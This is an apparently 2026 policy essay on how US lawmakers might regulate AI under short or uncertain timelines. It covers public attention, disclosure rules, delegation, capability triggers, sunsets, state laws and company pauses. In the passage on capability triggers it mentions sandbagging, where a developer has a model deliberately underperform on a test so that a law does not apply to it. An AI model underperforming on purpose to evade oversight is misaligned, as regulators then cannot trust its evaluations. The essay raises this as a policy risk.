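Research on state legislatures suggests that the parties may divide over AI for reasons other than attention. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied. Both parties supported early AI laws because neither had a settled position. Sponsors also relied on academics both sides trusted and placed their bills in policy areas where the parties were not already fighting. Cooperation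 got harder as AI became linked to issues identified with one party, as lobbyists organised, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

On this account, a widely discussed bill could keep bipartisan support if its sponsors kept it out of old disputes. The moratorium bill instead tied AI safety to union jobs and climate policy. But attention makes such ties more likely, because it gives politicians a reason to bring AI into their existing fights.

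### Who gains from quiet

The most obvious objection to Leicht's argument is that organised industry has an advantage on issues that get little public attention, as Culpepper's research and the late weakening of New York's RAISE Act both suggest.

Leicht replies that supporters of regulation, unlike the poor campaigners who took on big tobacco, have money and good contacts in Washington, and that companies know public anger could produce something worse for them than a compromise. The midterms support his claim about money, since the super PACs that favour stricter rules outspent their opponents. The Illinois law, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, is the best example of the compromise he wants.

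However, a threat of public anger only works if companies believe it. To make it believable, Leicht's negotiators would be relying on the populists he wants to restrain. The September accord, which has no penalties, also shows how little companies may offer even when voters are angry and an election is five weeks away.

One fight in Congress that autumn can support either side. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act with votes from most Democrats, and Trump said he would sign it. Chuck Schumer then called it a "fraud" and rallied Senate Democrats to block it. Leicht could say that election politics killed a compromise. But according to its critics in American Journal News, the bill only required state regulators to consider making data centres pay their own electricity costs, so public attention may have exposed how little it would have done.

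### The democratic objection

Some people object to the quiet approach even if it would produce better laws. They argue that decisions about AI could affect everyone's job and possibly everyone's survival, so voters should have a say before officials and experts settle them.

Leicht says this concern keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives in a republic have some right to work out a solution during their term, after which the public judges what they did. He wants to give policymakers until at least the next presidential election, and compares the delay to tidying a room before the sovereign comes to inspect it.

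Representatives often decide subjects such as aircraft certification without a public fight, and few people think this undemocratic. But Leicht also wants interest groups to spend money so that politicians don't raise a subject. Voters can't judge a record fairly if both sides have paid to keep them from hearing about it.

His answer also depends on the public having time to judge. In the earlier model, where transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives before voters choose a president in November 2028 is about 5% if the median is 24 years away, 12% if it is ten, 36% if it is three, and 74% if it is one. Anyone who expects transformative AI within about three years should doubt that the public will have that time.

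The argument is more convincing when limited to technical questions. About eight in ten Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control, so the goal they favor is fairly clear, but hardly any of them have a view on how an auditor should test a model. Politicians could debate the goal openly and leave the tests to specialists, provided the specialists publish their reasons.

### Attention came anyway

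By autumn 2026, Leicht's advice to delay public attention to AI was mostly out of date. The two super PAC networks largely kept AI out of their ads, which is close to what he recommended, though they probably did it to win votes. AI became an election issue anyway, through data centres, rogue agents and a researcher's resignation. Leicht had written that the people in AI policy control enough resources to nudge public attention, and they may have done so, but not enough to matter much.

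Leicht's account of what salient AI politics would look like has held up much better. Voters' anger about prices became anger about data centres, and politicians mostly responded by limiting construction. But attention was not always as destructive as he feared. After the election, for example, the Senate advanced a bill on permitting and electricity costs, a fairly technical subject. Leicht could answer that the public was paying attention to this issue anyway.

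Only the part of his case about details still applies. Voters will not follow every clause of a testing law, however much they care about AI, and few will read the minimum standards due on January 31 under the White House accord, but companies will read both closely. Supporters of stricter rules therefore need people in the discussions of these details too, with specific wording to propose.

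## Laws written for a short or uncertain timeline

Anyone who drafts that wording has to guess what AI will be like when the rule applies. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. A short timeline makes the dilemma worse by shrinking the period when legislators know enough to act and still can.

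Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, moving in small steps, and catching mistakes before they do much damage. Lawmaking by statute usually makes all three difficult.

### Acting, waiting and preparing

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws. He hoped companies' disclosures would show which risks were real, so legislators could later target those risks with the kind of strict rules he now wants.

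Dean Ball, a co-author of Trump's AI plan, objects to legislating early because it can lock in bad rules. His Hyperdimensional essay *How I Approach AI Policy* distinguishes "really good LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) from future systems that would call for a radically different policy. A statute written for chatbots could still be in force when those systems arrive, and be wrong for them. But Ball does not oppose every early rule. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines are among the shortest, proposed transparency requirements for frontier developers.

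In *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay, Leicht writes that the EU has already had to change the focus of its AI rules twice. It first added a late chapter on general-purpose models, which relied partly on how much computing power a company used to train them. Soon afterwards, companies found that they could make models much more capable by having them spend longer working on each answer, so training compute became a less useful measure for regulators. Leicht doubts that anyone can predict such shifts, because the same chips serve many kinds of AI, so a new data centre reveals little about next year's methods, and effects on jobs or growth may appear too late to help. He concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, although he supports smaller steps such as transparency.

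Changes in AI methods are a good reason to avoid detailed rules but a weaker reason to delay legislation. If the methods keep changing, a law written in 2029 will also fail to cover what legislators intended, unless they have become better at defining what it should cover.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to prepare by collecting information, hiring experts and writing flexible legal powers. The proposal is radical in how much it would spend. They argue that if there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

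The essay's premise that competent institutions take years to build is a good reason to start early, but it also means that on a short timeline, an agency founded in 2027 might not be ready in time. The essay, written in April 2026, accepts that substantive rules may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent. Seven months later, METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so legislators may have less time for preparation alone than the essay assumed.

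### What waiting has to earn

A calculation can show how much legislators would have to learn for a delay to be worthwhile. It is an illustration that uses the earlier model, with a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median of *m* years. Let V(*t*) be the value of a law that legislators start writing *t* years from now, provided that it takes effect in time. Its expected value is then proportional to

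V(*t*) × 2^(−*t*/*m*)

The second factor shrinks at a rate of ln 2 / *m* a year (ln 2 is about 0.69), so waiting is worthwhile only while V grows faster than that. The time the law takes to pass cancels out, because it lowers the odds by the same factor whenever legislators start.

| Median arrival | Yearly growth in the law's value needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| In 1 year | 69% |
| In 3 years | 23% |
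| In 10 years | 7% |
| In 24 years | 3% |

(These are continuous rates. Over a full year, 23% compounds to about 26%.)

Suppose the best law Congress could write today is 80% as good as a perfect one. Waiting can improve it by at most a quarter. If the median time to transformative AI is three years, waiting more than about a year is never worth it, even if the delay makes the law perfect. With a ten-year median, the limit is a little over three years. If today's best law is only half as good as a perfect one, the limits rise to three and ten years.

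The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- The law achieves nothing if it arrives late. For rules that would still help afterwards, the table overstates the cost of delay.
- The law achieves nothing before transformative AI arrives either. Incident reports are useful straight away, so for them the table understates the cost.
- The law does more good than harm. If today's version would be harmful on balance, no timeline justifies passing it.
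- Legislators get one attempt.

The last assumption matters most. If Congress could easily amend a law, it could pass a rough version now and improve it as it learned, so it would hardly need to choose between acting and waiting. But Winter and Bullock report that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and they expect that Congress would rarely reverse a broad AI law. The harder a law is to correct later, the better it has to be when it passes, and several legal tools exist largely to make correction easier.

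### Making companies report

A disclosure law saves time because legislators don't have to decide in advance which danger matters or how to prevent it. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which require companies to publish information, from reporting rules, which require them to send it to the government. Published information lets outside researchers check a company's work, while confidential reports can include details that would help a hacker or a competitor if made public.

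The laws in California and New York mostly require companies to publish information. Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the means to handle secret technical reports and would leave those to the federal government. In 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring such reports on safety test results and the protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

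Companies can comply with a disclosure law without disclosing what guides their safety decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and another that guides its decisions, and he worries that less careful companies would game such reports more. After the containment failures of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), called for mandatory incident reports combined with powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use unreleased models.

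Employees can fill some of the gaps, but SB 53's special protection covers only those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect other employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even when the company has broken no law. That matters because, as Winter and Bullock note, releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal.

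### Letting an agency update the rule

Legislators can set the aim of a law and let an agency change the details. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why they might want to. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock say this would have made the threshold more or less obsolete. That seems too strong, because the final run is only part of the cost and the bill would still have covered the biggest American models, though it would have missed DeepSeek's.

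An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them. This kind of rigidity can get a rule passed even though it makes the rule go out of date sooner.

A regulator can change only the details that the legislature delegates to it. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office largely decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but not whether the rules apply to models or to companies. Because the Act regulates models, officials and companies have to argue about when a modified model counts as a new one. They would mostly avoid this problem if the rules applied to companies.

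In the United States, courts are another obstacle. The Supreme Court has limited how much authority Congress can hand to agencies, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. A president can also misuse delegated powers. Winter and Bullock point to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals, although such powers would be the fastest response to loss of control.

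### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain ability. Legislators then don't have to forecast when that will happen, and if the trigger works, the rule will take effect at about the right time however fast AI advances. Congress has long used this method for unemployment insurance. Extra weeks of benefits begin automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level.

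Unemployment is much easier to measure than what an AI model can do. Leicht expects any legal trigger based on AI capabilities to be either too vague for companies to plan around or so specific that they can game it. A developer could have a model deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so that the law doesn't apply to it.

LawAI has published a more unusual design, in which a safety rule begins once AI can cheaply do the work of complying with it. In its example, a ban on exporting models with certain dangerous abilities would start a month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could:

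- identify the models that the ban covers, wrongly including or missing no more than 1%;
- do so for at most $10,000 a model;
- explain its answer clearly enough for a person to check.

This approach is a compromise that gives people who fear premature regulation a delay until compliance is cheap, and gives people who fear late regulation a law already on the books. But as the proposal acknowledges, a Secretary who dislikes the rule could block it by never making the finding. Dangerous abilities might also arrive before the automated compliance system does, in which case the law would not yet be in effect when it was needed. Starting the duty on a fixed date, or earlier if AI met the conditions, would help with both problems.

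### Expiry dates and annual bills

An expiry date makes it easier to vote for an uncertain law and forces legislators to revisit it, though they may not review it closely. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 PATRIOT Act surveillance provisions that were about to expire. It kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree.

An expiry date is a poor fit for a safeguard against something that could arrive at an unknown time. If Congress passed a law with a five-year life and the median for transformative AI was ten years away, the law would have about a 71% chance of expiring first. A review date avoids this because the law stays in force. SB 53, for example, requires a California department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature can ignore them. The Regulatory Review's *How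 to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators gather evidence and adjust continuously, for which they would need staff and legal authority.

Congress can also revise its AI legislation each year through the defence bill, without finding separate floor time. The bill for 2021 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organised federal AI research. Trump vetoed that defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode the veto, so the AI measure became law. According to Zvi, Amodei now supports three bills on AI chips in connection with the defence bill. However, party leaders settle most of the text privately and will remove a measure they consider a threat to the whole package, as they did with preemption in 2025.

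### States that act first

State legislatures can try out a rule while Congress is stuck, and other states can copy it. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when hackers had taken their data. The last of the 50 states followed in 2018, and Congress has still not passed a general law. AI rules have spread faster so far, but that history is a reason not to count on Congress following the states soon.

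A later federal law could also discard what the states have learned. Winter and Bullock want Congress to decide on a federal rule before preempting state rules on the same subject, which they say is how the country has always handled new technologies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) also opposes broad preemption and wants federal safety rules to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

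### Executive orders and company promises

Presidents and companies can act faster than any legislature because they don't have to win a vote, but they can reverse themselves just as fast. The White House Accord has this weakness, and so do the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026.

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Diario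 TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

He also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and would prohibit training or releasing models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A government agency would set the thresholds. The essay includes no values for them.

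OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen the limit as safeguards improve. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Using perplexity could also repeat the mistake that Leicht describes, because a model can become much more capable through later training, or by thinking for longer, without predicting ordinary text any better.

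The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods do more:

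| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

(All of these are medians with wide ranges. The second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.)

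Even the larger delays are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. In the earlier comparison, a law that takes a year to pass has a 50% chance of passing before transformative AI arrives if the median arrival date is one year away. Moving the median back by three days raises that chance to 50.3%, and moving it back by two months raises it to about 55%. A compulsory waiting period can't give Congress more time to pass the law that creates it, so companies would have to adopt the waiting period voluntarily first.

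Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and the company decides which research qualifies. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland views the 14 days more favourably, partly because Anthropic will get practice at waiting. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

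The companies themselves give the best argument against relying on their promises. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. If a company that is careful alone loses ground to rivals, each company will be tempted to be less careful, and a law that binds all of them would reduce that temptation.

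### Which tools need wide attention

Some of these tools can pass with hardly any public interest, but others probably need more. The middle column of the table is a judgement based on who would oppose each tool.

| Tool | Does it need wide public attention? | Who can undo or stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | Little, since leading developers accept them | The legislature that passed them |
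| Agency power to update definitions | Little | Courts, or a president who opposes the rule |
| Agency power to block a model | Probably a lot | Courts, or a president who opposes the rule |
| Duties with a capability trigger | Little, and attention may get in the way | Whoever decides that AI has met the conditions |
| Expiry and review dates | Little, until renewal | Legislators who let the law lapse or ignore the review |
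| Amendments to the defence bill | Little, if party leaders agree | Party leaders before passage, or a later Congress |
| State laws | Some, if companies oppose them | Congress, through preemption |
| Executive orders and company promises | No vote needed, but attention can prompt them | A president, or the company itself |

The power to block a model is the hardest to enact without much public attention, because using it could cost a company billions of dollars. Anthropic's support should make it easier to pass, but a company can support the principle and still fight over the thresholds.

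Leicht notes that a politician gets little credit for a law that does nothing for years, so laws that wait for a trigger suit issues that voters are ignoring. After the 2026 elections, members of Congress who campaigned on AI will want results they can show before 2028. They could put a trigger in a bill that also does something visible immediately, such as requiring incident reports within days.

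Funding for testing needs the least public attention. Winter and Bullock want Congress to begin by writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, into law and increasing its funding, which is roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart gets. Few voters would notice the budget change, but both a trigger and a power to block models would depend on having people who can test those models.
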